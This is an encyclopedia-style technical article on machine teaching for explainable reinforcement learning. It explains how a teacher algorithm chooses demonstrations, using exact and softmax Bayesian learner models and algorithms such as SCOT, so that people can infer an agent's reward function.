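# Bayesian selection of demonstrations that reveal a reinforcement-learning agent's reward function

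## Showing an agent's behaviour so that people can infer its reward function

Bayesian selection of demonstrations is a way to explain an artificial agent, such as a delivery robot or the software that drives a car, by example. The agent learns its behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function sets those numbers. A second algorithm, the teacher, is given the reward function and chooses a few examples of the agent's behaviour to show a person. It chooses them using a mathematical model of how each example would change the person's beliefs about the reward function. The aim is for the person to be able to predict what the agent will do in situations they have not yet seen it face.

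*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held et al., 2017) describes a self-driving car that must change lanes before a right turn. The car brakes suddenly and merges behind another vehicle, because its reward function puts safety far above speed. The braking may frighten a passenger who does not know this and so does not expect it. People learn the car's priorities if they ride in it for long enough, but they learn very little from most driving. On a highway with no other cars nearby, a cautious car and an aggressive one both keep their lane at the speed limit, so the trade-off between safety and speed shows only when another car is in the way.

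One reason to show people an agent's behaviour instead of its reward function is that they can find raw rewards and costs overwhelming when the behaviour is complex, according to earlier research cited by Narayan (2025) in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*. A passenger also doesn't need the formula. Huang and colleagues ask only that people understand the trade-offs qualitatively, well enough to anticipate what the car will do.

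Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and lists 13 works that summarise an agent through sequences of its behaviour. Some of them choose the sequences by a rule of thumb. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, for instance, picks out moments when the agent is in a state that its own value estimates indicate is important. The Bayesian approach instead values an example by what a viewer could infer from it.

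### The agent, its reward and a delivery robot

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function R, a discount factor γ, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It may specify one action or assign probabilities to several. Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A demonstration is a trajectory shown to a person to explain the agent.

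The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

Almost all the work in this line gives the reward function a simple form:

R = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ is a list of features, measured aspects of behaviour such as distance to other cars, and w is a list of weights that set how much each feature counts. The reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this form for tasks such as driving, where people find it hard to specify exactly how one goal trades off against another. Huang and colleagues point out that the linear form loses no generality,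 because features can be arbitrarily complex.

In a simplified example from Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, a robot on a grid has to carry a package to a destination. It receives a reward of −3 for each patch of mud it crosses and −1 for each step. With the features "mud crossed" and "steps taken", its weights are w = (−3, −1), and a route with m mud patches and n steps earns −3m − n if one ignores discounting. (The version in the paper has a third feature, a recharging station worth 3.5.) The location of the mud varies between maps, but the reward function stays the same. Lee and colleagues call such a family of MDPs a domain. Because the maps share a reward function, a viewer can use what they learn about the weights on one map to predict the robot's behaviour on another. The modelled viewer starts out believing that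 steps carry a penalty, and so has a bias towards the shortest path, but has to learn how the penalty for mud compares with the penalty for a step.

### Reasoning from behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward function to produce behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced the IRL problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. IRL is related to revealed preference in economics, the practice of inferring what people want from what they choose.

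No such inference can start from behaviour alone. As Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress, it also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how an agent with a given reward function would act. In the Bayesian version of IRL this assumption enters as a probability. The observer begins with a prior P(w), the probability of each candidate set of weights before seeing anything. After demonstrations ξ₁ to ξₙ, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

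P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ₁ | w) × … × P(ξₙ | w)

Each factor P(ξ | w) is the probability the observer would assign to that trajectory if w were the agent's true weights. The factors multiply because, once w is fixed, one trajectory gives no further information about another.

Suppose a passenger thinks a car is equally likely to be cautious or aggressive. Both kinds drive alike on an empty road, so the passenger's belief stays at 50% no matter how far the car goes. Then the car speeds up and cuts in front of another. If the passenger expects an aggressive car to do this 90% of the time and a cautious one 10% of the time, the probability of "aggressive" rises to 90% by Bayes' rule, and a second such merge raises it to almost 99%. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) The teacher's model of the learner is largely a choice of P(ξ | w), how likely the learner thinks behaviour ξ is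 under reward parameters w. A teacher with the wrong P(ξ | w) will misjudge which examples are informative.

Choosing the examples is a problem in machine teaching, which Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the inverse of machine learning. In machine learning the data are given and the program looks for a model that fits them. In machine teaching the desired model is given, and the teacher looks for the cheapest set of data that will lead a student to it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) singled out a student who uses IRL as a concrete setting worth studying from the teacher's side. For that student, Brown and Niekum ask for the smallest set of demonstrations D that satisfies

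w* · (μ* − μ̂) ≤ ε

where w* stands for the true weights, μ* for the expected discounted feature totals of the agent's own policy, and μ̂ for those of the policy that the student would adopt after seeing D. The left-hand side is the reward, by the agent's own standard, that the student's policy would lose. With ε = 0 the student must do as well as the agent.

Huang and colleagues have a slightly different goal. They look for a sequence of environments that leads the modelled viewer to give the highest possible probability to w* after watching the agent act optimally in each. The teacher controls only where the other cars are and where the agent starts, and the agent's reward function determines how it acts from there.

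### Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect observer can't recover an agent's exact reward function from its behaviour, because infinitely many reward functions would have produced any given optimal policy. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, traced it to several causes, only one of which should concern a teacher.

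Some of the ambiguity comes from the scale of the rewards. If the delivery robot's weights were (−6, −2) instead of (−3, −1), it would take the same routes on every map, just as a shopper would make the same choices with prices in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every state also leaves behaviour unchanged. Together with scaling, this makes rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states equivalent to (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). The result about constants may not hold when a task ends at a goal and the rewards stop there. Only the scale is arbitrary for the delivery robot, because adding 1 to the reward of each step would remove the penalty for taking a step, and the robot could then wander indefinitely.

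A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is optimal when all rewards are zero. No amount of further observation can rule it out. Lee and colleagues therefore require the weight vector to have length 1, which excludes the all-zero vector, whose length is 0, and also fixes the scale of the weights. The robot's weights become roughly (−0.95, −0.32), still in a 3-to-1 ratio.

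Untested trade-offs are the serious cause of ambiguity. On a map without mud, the robot takes the shortest path whether the penalty for mud is 3, 30 or zero. Amin and Singh describe a less obvious case, in which an agent in a maze always walks the shortest way to a square x. Perhaps only x carries a reward, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the journey. The agent's behaviour in the original maze fits both explanations. If an experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, then y must be rewarding, and the observer also learns something about the size of its reward.

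More evidence of the right kind can reduce this ambiguity, unlike the others. Amin, Jiang and Singh show in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no single task can identify a reward function, but an observer who can set the tasks freely can find it to any desired accuracy by binary search, halving the remaining uncertainty with each demonstration. Real teachers have less freedom, since they can move the mud but can't change the laws of motion. However, they already know the true weights, which the observer doesn't, so they can choose situations in which those weights and the plausible wrong ones lead to different behaviour. Each such demonstration constrains the weights.

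### People in the learner's place

IRL began as a way for machines to learn from people. In Abbeel and Ng's work, a human expert demonstrates a task and an algorithm tries to recover the reward function the expert is following. Abbeel and Ng could accept that the algorithm might never find the expert's actual reward function, because the policy it produced would still perform about as well as the expert under that function. The method described here reverses the roles, with a person inferring the reward function from the machine's behaviour.

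*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) gave the first algorithm for optimally teaching tasks that involve a sequence of decisions, with an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program as the student. The paper's example is an agent that prefers to reach its target through green, shaded areas. A well-chosen starting point reveals this preference because the agent takes the shaded road when another is available. A second starting point reveals nothing, and a third reveals only a preference about road length. The human participants in the experiment were teachers, some of whom received advice based on the algorithm.

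Huang and colleagues treat people as the learners. Their 2016 workshop abstract, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, observes that earlier work had people teaching machines and assumed exact inference, which people will not perform. The full 2017 paper explains that a person watching a car doesn't know its precise position and speed at every moment, and can't necessarily tell an optimal trajectory from a slightly suboptimal one. The exact learner in the earlier work rejects a reward function at the first sign of suboptimality, so it is probably a poor model of a passenger.

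Later work has mostly refined that model of the viewer. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chose demonstrations based on what the viewer would otherwise have expected the robot to do. In 2024, Lee and colleagues added tests between demonstrations so that the teacher could revise its model of the viewer during teaching. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein applied Bayesian IRL to policy summaries, which are small sets of examples meant to convey an agent's behaviour as a whole. Their workshop paper appears in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, collected by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Narayan's thesis, which became more widely available in August 2026, has viewers correct deliberately wrong demonstrations and keeps the same underlying model of how they learn.

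When a machine infers a person's preferences, the difficulty is in how those preferences relate to behaviour, which Skalse and Abate consider practically impossible to capture in a simple model. When the roles are reversed, this relationship is easier to model, since the agent is artificial and the teacher knows its reward function. The difficulty is then in how the person reasons about the agent, which the teacher can only guess.

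### What the method takes for granted

The works in this line share a set of assumptions, and most of them state these openly.

- The viewer knows the features but not the weights. Lee and colleagues assume that the viewer knows the entire MDP apart from w. This takes back some of the generality of the linear reward, because a feature can be as complicated as one likes only if the viewer can still recognise it. Huang and colleagues left the question of how people and robots might come to agree on the relevant features to future work.
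- The teacher knows the true weights. Where engineers wrote the reward function by hand this is trivial. Where the agent's objective is itself uncertain, someone has to estimate it first, and the demonstrations can be no better than the estimate.
- The agent acts optimally for those weights, and the same weights govern it in every situation. A trajectory that comes from a planning error or an unfinished training run would lead the viewer to a false conclusion, and more efficiently the better the teacher had chosen it.
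- The viewer infers rewards from behaviour, in roughly the way the learner model says. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people use different models in different contexts, though Narayan reports that those who reasoned in an IRL-like way predicted the robot best.

Human teachers don't limit their demonstrations to ordinary optimal behaviour. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026), a paper by Ho and colleagues that dates from 2016, people teaching a task took different paths from those they would take if they were just doing it. In the paper's model, the more strongly a trajectory would lead an observer to the right reward function, the more likely a demonstrator is to choose it. A person who expects a robot to demonstrate this way might think every turn it takes is meant to teach them something, when the robot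 is only following its policy and the teacher has chosen only the map.

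## How demonstrations rule out reward functions for an exact learner

The first algorithms for choosing demonstrations assumed an exact learner, who discards every reward function under which a demonstration is not optimal. A demonstration therefore leaves only the reward functions that satisfy a few inequalities, which are simple enough to solve by hand for the delivery robot.

### The constraint from one demonstration

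Suppose an agent follows trajectory ξ when it could have followed ξ′. If it acts optimally for the weights w, then ξ must earn at least as much reward as ξ′ under those weights. Writing φ(ξ) for the discounted feature totals of a trajectory, this means

w · (φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0

A viewer who knows the features can compute the difference in brackets, so only w is unknown. The weights that satisfy the inequality fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is a line when there are two weights and a plane when there are three. It passes through the origin because doubling all the weights doesn't change which trajectory is better.

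For the delivery robot, w₁ is the mud weight and w₂ the step weight. On one map the direct route crosses a single patch and the way round takes two extra steps. The robot goes round. Its trajectory has one mud crossing fewer than the direct route and two steps more, so the difference in features is (−1, 2) and the constraint is

−w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0

With the step weight fixed at −1, w₁ can be no higher than −2, so mud costs at least 2. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this detour as its opening example. On a second map the way round takes four extra steps, and the robot walks through the mud. The difference is now (1, −4), which gives

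w₁ − 4w₂ ≥ 0

and mud costs at most 4. The true cost of 3 lies inside the remaining interval. If the robot then declines a six-step detour on a third map, the viewer can conclude that mud costs at most 6, which they already knew.

Detours on a grid always add an even number of steps, so choices involving a single patch of mud can't narrow the interval further, but choices involving several patches can. If the direct route crosses three patches and the detour takes eight extra steps, the robot takes the detour, because the three patches carry a total penalty of 9. This shows that the penalty per patch is at least 8/3, or about 2.67. A viewer who believes the penalty is 2.5 will correctly predict every choice involving a single patch, but will wrongly expect the robot to cross these three.

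### Behaviour equivalence classes

The behaviour equivalence class of a set of demonstrations is the set of reward functions under which all of them are optimal. It is the region where all the half-spaces overlap. After the first two maps, it contains every reward function whose penalty for a patch of mud is between two and four times its penalty for a step.

The size of this region is a natural measure of how much the viewer still has to learn. Because the weight vectors all have length 1, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals* can measure the region as an area on the surface of a sphere. With two weights the sphere is a circle, and a viewer who knows only that steps carry a penalty starts with half of it, or 180 degrees. The two-step detour leaves an arc of about 27 degrees, and the second demonstration reduces it to about 12.5 degrees.

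A learner that has to act must choose a single set of weights within the region. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a robot does best, on average, by acting on the mean of the weights it still considers possible. If its belief is spread evenly over mud penalties from 2 to 4, it should act as though the penalty is 3.

A policy has a behaviour equivalence class too, made up of the reward functions under which the policy is optimal in every state. Demonstrations of the policy can't narrow the possibilities any further than this. To find the boundaries, researchers usually go through the states one at a time and compare the agent's action with each alternative:

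w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here a is the agent's action in state s, b is another action, and μ gives the expected feature totals if the agent takes a given action once and then follows its policy.

Brown and Niekum illustrate this on a grid of six cells. The exit is in the top left corner, and a grey cell separates it from the top right corner. Starting from the top right, the agent takes two extra steps to go round the grey cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, the comparison gives

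(1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) × (white weight) ≥ (grey weight)

The sum in brackets is 2.539. Both weights are negative, so the penalty for a grey cell must be at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. Without discounting, this bound would be 3, but the extra white cells come late in the route, so discounting reduces their weight. This trajectory alone reveals the policy's whole equivalence class. A demonstration from a less useful starting cell does not rule out equal penalties for the two colours.

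### Choosing where the agent starts

Cakmak and Lopes's teaching algorithm selects demonstrations by their starting state. It sets upper and lower limits on each weight and randomly draws many weight vectors within them. The share of vectors that satisfy every constraint so far estimates the learner's remaining uncertainty. For each possible starting state, the algorithm computes the agent's optimal trajectory and counts how many of the remaining vectors that trajectory would eliminate. It adds the trajectory that eliminates the most to the teaching set and repeats until the uncertainty falls below a threshold.

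This method is greedy: it looks for the best next demonstration without reconsidering the set as a whole. Cakmak and Lopes prove that it still achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reduction in uncertainty possible with the best set of the same size. The proof relies on diminishing returns. A demonstration can't eliminate more reward functions late in the sequence than it would have at the start, because earlier demonstrations may already have eliminated some of them.

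The algorithm tends to start the agent near a point where its choice between two routes would change. One test map has a short route over dark ground and a longer one over light ground. When both carry the same penalty, the algorithm picks the furthest point from which the two routes are equally long. When dark ground carries a larger penalty, that starting point is less informative, because equal penalties could also explain the agent's route. The algorithm instead starts the agent where the dark route is much shorter but the agent still slightly prefers the light one. One demonstration is enough in either case. On a second map, with two goals, one demonstration is not enough, because an agent that walks to one goal might be avoiding the other.

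An IRL program that learned from randomly chosen starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to reach a similar level on the first map, and about 8 times as many on the second. People also had trouble finding good starting points. Of 40 people who taught without advice, 5 chose an optimal set, even though the best teacher stood to win $4. Of another 40 who read that a path is more informative when the alternatives near its start are also good options, 17 did. The advice reduced the learner's average uncertainty in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

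### Brown and Niekum's set-cover algorithm

Shrinking the volume of possible weights isn't quite the same as teaching the policy. Brown and Niekum point out that the stopping threshold needs tuning for every task. If it is too low, the algorithm never stops, and if it is too high, the learner may learn a poor policy. Random sampling also estimates the volume poorly when there are many features.

Ties between choices can make Cakmak and Lopes's algorithm stop too early. Suppose the delivery robot can cross two patches of mud or take six extra steps. Either choice lowers its reward by 6, so it may do one or the other. A learner who sees it do both can conclude that each patch of mud lowers the reward by exactly 3. The weight vectors that fit this conclusion form a flat sheet, which has no volume, so the algorithm registers zero uncertainty and stops, even if the reward has a third feature,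 such as the recharging station, that the learner knows nothing about.

Brown and Niekum's own algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does without volumes. It treats teaching as a set-cover problem, in which one has a list of items and a collection of overlapping sets and looks for the fewest sets that together contain every item. The items are the constraints that define the policy's equivalence class, and each trajectory is a set containing the constraints it reveals. The algorithm has five steps:

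1. Find the agent's optimal policy, and compute the expected feature totals for every action in every state.
2. Write down the constraint that comes from comparing the policy's action in each state with each alternative.
3. Remove the redundant constraints. For each one, a linear program (a standard method for maximising a sum under linear limits) checks whether the others already enforce it. "Mud costs at most 6" goes, because "mud costs at most 4" is stricter.
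4. Run the policy from every possible starting state and record which constraints each trajectory reveals.
5. Pick the trajectory that reveals the most constraints, cross those off the list, and repeat until the list is empty.

For the delivery robot on maps with single patches, two constraints remain after the third step, that the penalty for mud is at least 2 and that it is at most 4. A trajectory in which the robot goes round one patch and later walks through another may reveal both constraints, in which case the algorithm needs no other trajectory. Once the demonstrations cover every constraint on the list, any weights strictly inside the equivalence class lead the learner to the agent's own policy, so the learner loses no reward. The method is also fast, because it solves a full reinforcement-learning problem only once, in the first step.

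Brown and Niekum give the algorithm's guarantee as 1 − 1/e, the same 63% as before. This is the standard guarantee for a greedy method that covers as much of the list as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. When the aim is to cover the whole list with as few demonstrations as possible, the standard greedy bound is looser and depends on the length of the list. With ten constraints, the greedy set could be up to 2.9 times as large as the smallest one. The guarantee also requires error-free demonstrations and a learner who assumes they are error-free. A Bayesian learner who assumes this is an exact learner, because it gives zero probability to any reward function under which another action would have been better than the one demonstrated.

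Brown and Niekum measured the savings by running the algorithm on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. Each demonstration was one state and the agent's action there. An IRL program learned from the chosen demonstrations.

| Method | Average number of demonstrations | Wrong actions afterwards | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.97 seconds |
| SCOT with redundant constraints kept | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12.4 seconds |
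| Volume method, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | negligible |

Removing redundant constraints cut the number of demonstrations by almost three-quarters with hardly any effect on accuracy. The volume method ran for nearly three hours and chose the fewest demonstrations, but only because it stopped too early. The learner did worse with them than with random demonstrations. The comparison with random choice best shows the value of careful selection, because the two sets are nearly the same size. Careful selection reduced the learner's errors from about 10% with random demonstrations to under 1%.

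A learner can get even more from demonstrations if it takes into account that a teacher chose them. Brown and Niekum also built such a learner, which favours reward functions that the demonstrations would teach well. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned more efficiently than standard Bayesian IRL. SCOT's exact learner, by contrast, only checks whether each demonstration is optimal under a given reward function.

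### Several environments and other kinds of feedback

SCOT teaches in one environment and uses only demonstrations. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, remove both restrictions. Their teacher can also say which of two trajectories is better (a comparison), improve on a trajectory (a correction), or halt one partway through (an emergency stop). If the teacher never errs, each kind of feedback produces the same sort of half-space as a demonstration:

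w · (features of the preferred trajectory − features of the rejected one) ≥ 0

The teacher can therefore mix all four kinds of feedback freely. A single demonstration produces many such constraints because it compares the agent's action with the alternatives in every state the agent visits, whereas a single piece of any other kind produces only one. In a small grid world, Larian and colleagues gave the learner between 1 and 20 randomly drawn pieces of feedback. Demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights at every amount of feedback, though by 15 pieces the set left by comparisons was nearly as small.

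Larian and colleagues prove, however, that when feedback is unlimited, a complete set of comparisons leaves strictly fewer possible weights than a complete set of demonstrations, except in degenerate cases. Demonstrations show the best trajectory from each start but may not show which of two inferior trajectories is worse. A viewer doesn't need to know this to predict the agent in that environment, but it may matter in another where a wall blocks the best route and the agent has to choose between the other two.

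Larian and colleagues also give a condition under which a second environment helps: its trajectories must differ in some combination of features that the first environment never varies. If the delivery robot's first map has no mud, a map with mud still helps, however much feedback the teacher has already given on the first.

Their extension of SCOT therefore solves two set-cover problems. It first picks environments that together make every constraint available, then picks the pieces of feedback within them. They tested it on 50 grid worlds and 50 lava-filled mazes, holding out ten of each from the teaching. In the held-out environments, the learner's regret (the reward it lost by not acting optimally) was zero in the grid worlds and close to zero in the mazes. Regret was higher in both when a teacher chose the same amount of feedback at random. That teacher also chose the environments at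 random, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing good environments from that of choosing good feedback.

The learners in these tests are IRL programs that receive error-free feedback. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work, and their results don't show that people would learn as much from the same choices.

### When a viewer can't tell perfect from almost perfect

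Huang and colleagues write the exact learner as a special case of Bayesian updating. The probability P(ξ | w) of trajectory ξ given reward weights w is 1 if no other trajectory in the same environment would earn more under w, and 0 otherwise. A single zero eliminates w permanently because the posterior multiplies these probabilities together. To apply this rule correctly, a viewer would have to know, for every candidate set of weights, whether the trajectory is optimal.

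A small misjudgement can make an exact learner permanently rule out the true reward function. Suppose a person watches the delivery robot go round the first patch of mud and correctly concludes that the penalty for mud is at least 2. On the second map, the robot goes through the mud instead of taking a detour that is four steps longer, but the person thinks the detour is only two steps longer. They conclude that the penalty is at most 2. The only value left is exactly 2, and no later demonstration can bring back the true penalty of 3.

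The examples that teach an exact learner most are also the easiest for a person to misjudge. On the two informative maps, the robot's route is better than the alternative by only one point of reward. When the robot declines the six-step detour, its route is better by three points, so a person could judge that case more easily, but by then an exact learner learns nothing new from it. A teacher that assumes an exact learner may also stop too soon. Huang and colleagues note that if the modelled viewer has too little tolerance for near misses, one or a few examples will seem to be enough.

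Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe SCOT's examples as ones that "delicately straddle decision-making boundaries". They showed 54 people two or three demonstrations in each of three grid games, then asked them to predict the agent's route on new maps. People who saw SCOT's examples gave an optimal route in 61% of the tests, compared with 65% for those who saw moderately informative examples and 67% for those who saw the least informative ones. The differences were not statistically significant, and with 18 people in each group, a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. Still, the SCOT group showed no sign of the advantage that the exact model predicts. The more informative the demonstrations were by the model's measure, the less informative people tended to rate them.

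Exactness can be a disadvantage for machines as well. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal a robot expected its demonstrator to be. The demonstrator was a simulated human who chose paths that would teach the robot. The robot's regret was lowest at an intermediate setting. When it expected random behaviour it learned nothing, and when it expected perfect behaviour it couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that share an optimal trajectory. A learner that allows for some error can favour reward weights under which the demonstrated trajectory beats the alternatives by a wide margin, whereas an exact learner doesn't take the size of the margin into account.

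## How an approximate learner updates beliefs about the reward

An exact learner can permanently rule out the true reward function after misjudging a single demonstration. An approximate learner is more cautious, but it updates its beliefs by the same rule, multiplying the prior P(w) by the likelihood P(ξ | w) of each demonstration. The likelihood contains all the assumptions about how the learner interprets behaviour. An exact learner's likelihoods are all 0 or 1, whereas an approximate learner either also assigns 1 to demonstrations that nearly match what it expects under w or uses values between 0 and 1.

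In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir suggest several priors. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows nothing about the rewards, while one that peaks at zero suits a world where most states have negligible rewards. For tasks with a goal, they suggest a prior that favours very low and very high rewards over moderate ones. In the delivery example, the viewer's initial belief that steps carry a penalty belongs in the prior.

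### The softmax likelihood

Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 paper also introduced the most widely used likelihood, which lets a machine learn from an expert who sometimes makes mistakes. It relies on action values. The value Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of an action in a compact form. With β for their confidence parameter, it is

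P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q*(s, b))

where exp(x) means e raised to the power x, and the sum runs over every action b available in that state. This function is a softmax: it favours the action with the highest value but leaves some probability for the others. Only the differences between values matter. If there are two options and one is better by Δ, its probability is 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). With β = 1, the viewer expects the agent to choose the better option 73% of the time when it is better by one point, and 95% of the time when it is better by three.

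The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the viewer expects the agent to choose well. As *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains, β = 0 makes every choice equally likely, and as β approaches infinity, all the probability moves to the optimal actions. A viewer with β = 0 would learn nothing from any demonstration. In the infinite limit, the viewer becomes an exact learner, except that the softmax divides the probability between actions that tie for best.

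Ramachandran and Amir calculate the probability of a whole trajectory by multiplying the probabilities of its actions. This works because they assume that the agent follows one fixed policy and isn't trying things out in order to learn. In their setting, β represents confidence in the expert's skill. Here it represents the viewer's imprecision, because a robot that demonstrates its own policy makes no mistakes by its own standard.

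### Three reward functions and two maps

Suppose a viewer knows that the delivery robot loses 1 point for each step, and thinks the penalty for a patch of mud is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5 points. The true penalty is 3. On each map the robot has two options, and the viewer's β is 1.

On the first map, the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. If mud costs 1, the detour scores one point lower than the direct route, and the viewer would have given it a probability of 0.27. If mud costs 3, the detour scores one point higher and has a probability of 0.73. If mud costs 5, it scores three points higher and has a probability of 0.95. Because the priors are equal, dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives the posterior.

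On the second map, the robot walks through a patch of mud when avoiding it would take four extra steps. The three likelihoods are now 0.95, 0.73 and 0.27. The viewer multiplies each one by its earlier value, then divides each product by the sum of the three products.

| Cost of mud | Prior | After the two-step detour | After the declined four-step detour as well | Exact learner after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
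| 1 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0 |

After the first demonstration, costs of 3 and 5 fit equally well for the exact learner. The softmax learner assigns a higher probability to 5 than to the true cost of 3, because a cost of 5 would make the detour more clearly the right choice. After the second demonstration, the exact learner is certain of the true cost, but the softmax learner assigns it a probability only slightly above one half.

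The softmax viewer also learns from easy examples. If the robot then declines a six-step detour, the exact learner gains nothing, but the softmax viewer's probability for the true cost rises from 0.51 to 0.54. More maps like the first two would raise it faster. Each further pair roughly doubles the odds of a cost of 3 against either rival, so the viewer would need five of each kind, ten demonstrations in all, to reach 0.95.

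The formula would give the same result if the teacher replayed the first two clips five times, because it treats each viewing as a separate choice that the robot might have made differently. A person who knows that the robot always does the same thing on the same map would learn nothing from a replay. A teacher that uses this likelihood should therefore avoid repeating examples.

A viewer can give the true reward function a low probability and still make good predictions. After both maps, the viewer's average estimate of the penalty for mud is exactly 3. A viewer who predicts the robot's routes from that average will do as well as the exact learner, despite being only 51% sure of the true reward function.

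### How much depends on the rationality parameter

In the same example, the posterior probability of the true cost after both maps is 0.34 with β = 0.1, which is hardly more than the prior, and above 0.999 with β = 10. A teacher that assumes β = 10 would stop after two demonstrations, even if the real viewer had a β of 1 and was only 51% sure.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* finds that overestimating β is particularly harmful when a machine infers rewards from human choices. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of a person can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, the error in the reward consistently fell as the assumed model came closer to how people really behaved. Both papers study machines that learn from people, whereas a teacher uses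 the likelihood to predict what a person will conclude, so neither result carries over directly. Overestimating β is still a concern for a teacher, because it makes the teacher treat weak evidence as conclusive.

β is hard to measure because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. A robot with weights (−6, −2) takes the same routes as one with weights (−3, −1), but every difference in reward is twice as large, so a softmax viewer expects it to choose more reliably. Halving β exactly cancels this effect. Choices alone therefore can't reveal β, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating it requires a calibration reward function that the researchers already know.

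Lee and colleagues fix the scale by giving every weight vector a length of 1. The choice of scale makes no difference to an exact learner, but it changes what the teacher thinks a softmax viewer believes. Scaling to length 1 shrinks the weights for mud costs of 1, 3 and 5 by factors of 1.4, 3.2 and 5.1. Even if the teacher raises β to 3.2 to compensate, so that the viewer expects the same behaviour as before under the true weights, the posterior after both maps becomes 0.10, 0.57 and 0.32 instead of 0.24, 0.51 and 0.24.

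### Five models of an imprecise viewer

The softmax is only one way to model a viewer who can't tell an optimal trajectory from a nearly optimal one. Huang and colleagues built a family of models from two choices, both based on the same comparison. For each candidate w, the viewer compares the trajectory they saw with the optimal trajectory under w, and d is the distance between the two.

The first choice is how the viewer uses this distance, d. In the deterministic version, the viewer eliminates w if d is greater than a tolerance τ and otherwise leaves its probability unchanged. In the probabilistic version, the viewer multiplies the probability of w by exp(−λd), which never eliminates w entirely. A larger λ penalizes the same distance more.

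The second choice is how to measure distance:

- By reward. The distance is how much less the observed trajectory earns than the best one, by the standard of w. This describes a viewer who has trouble adding up and comparing the rewards of two trajectories.
- By position. The distance is the average gap between the two trajectories at each moment. This describes a viewer who confuses trajectories that look alike.
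- By type of manoeuvre. The distance is zero if both trajectories follow the same strategy, such as merging ahead of another car, and infinite if they don't. This viewer ignores all differences within a strategy.

The measures can disagree. If a robot can pass a building on either side and one way is slightly longer, the two routes earn similar rewards but are far apart in position. A route that clips the corner of a mud patch may run right beside one that misses it, but earn much less reward. A teacher that measures by reward would predict that the viewer learns little from the first case and more from the second, while one that measures by position would predict the opposite.

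| Distance | Viewer eliminates | Viewer lowers the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Keeps w if the shortfall is at most τ | Multiplies by exp(−λ × shortfall) |
| Position | Keeps w if the average gap is at most τ | Multiplies by exp(−λ × average gap) |
| Manoeuvre | Keeps w if the manoeuvre is the same | Gives the same result as elimination |

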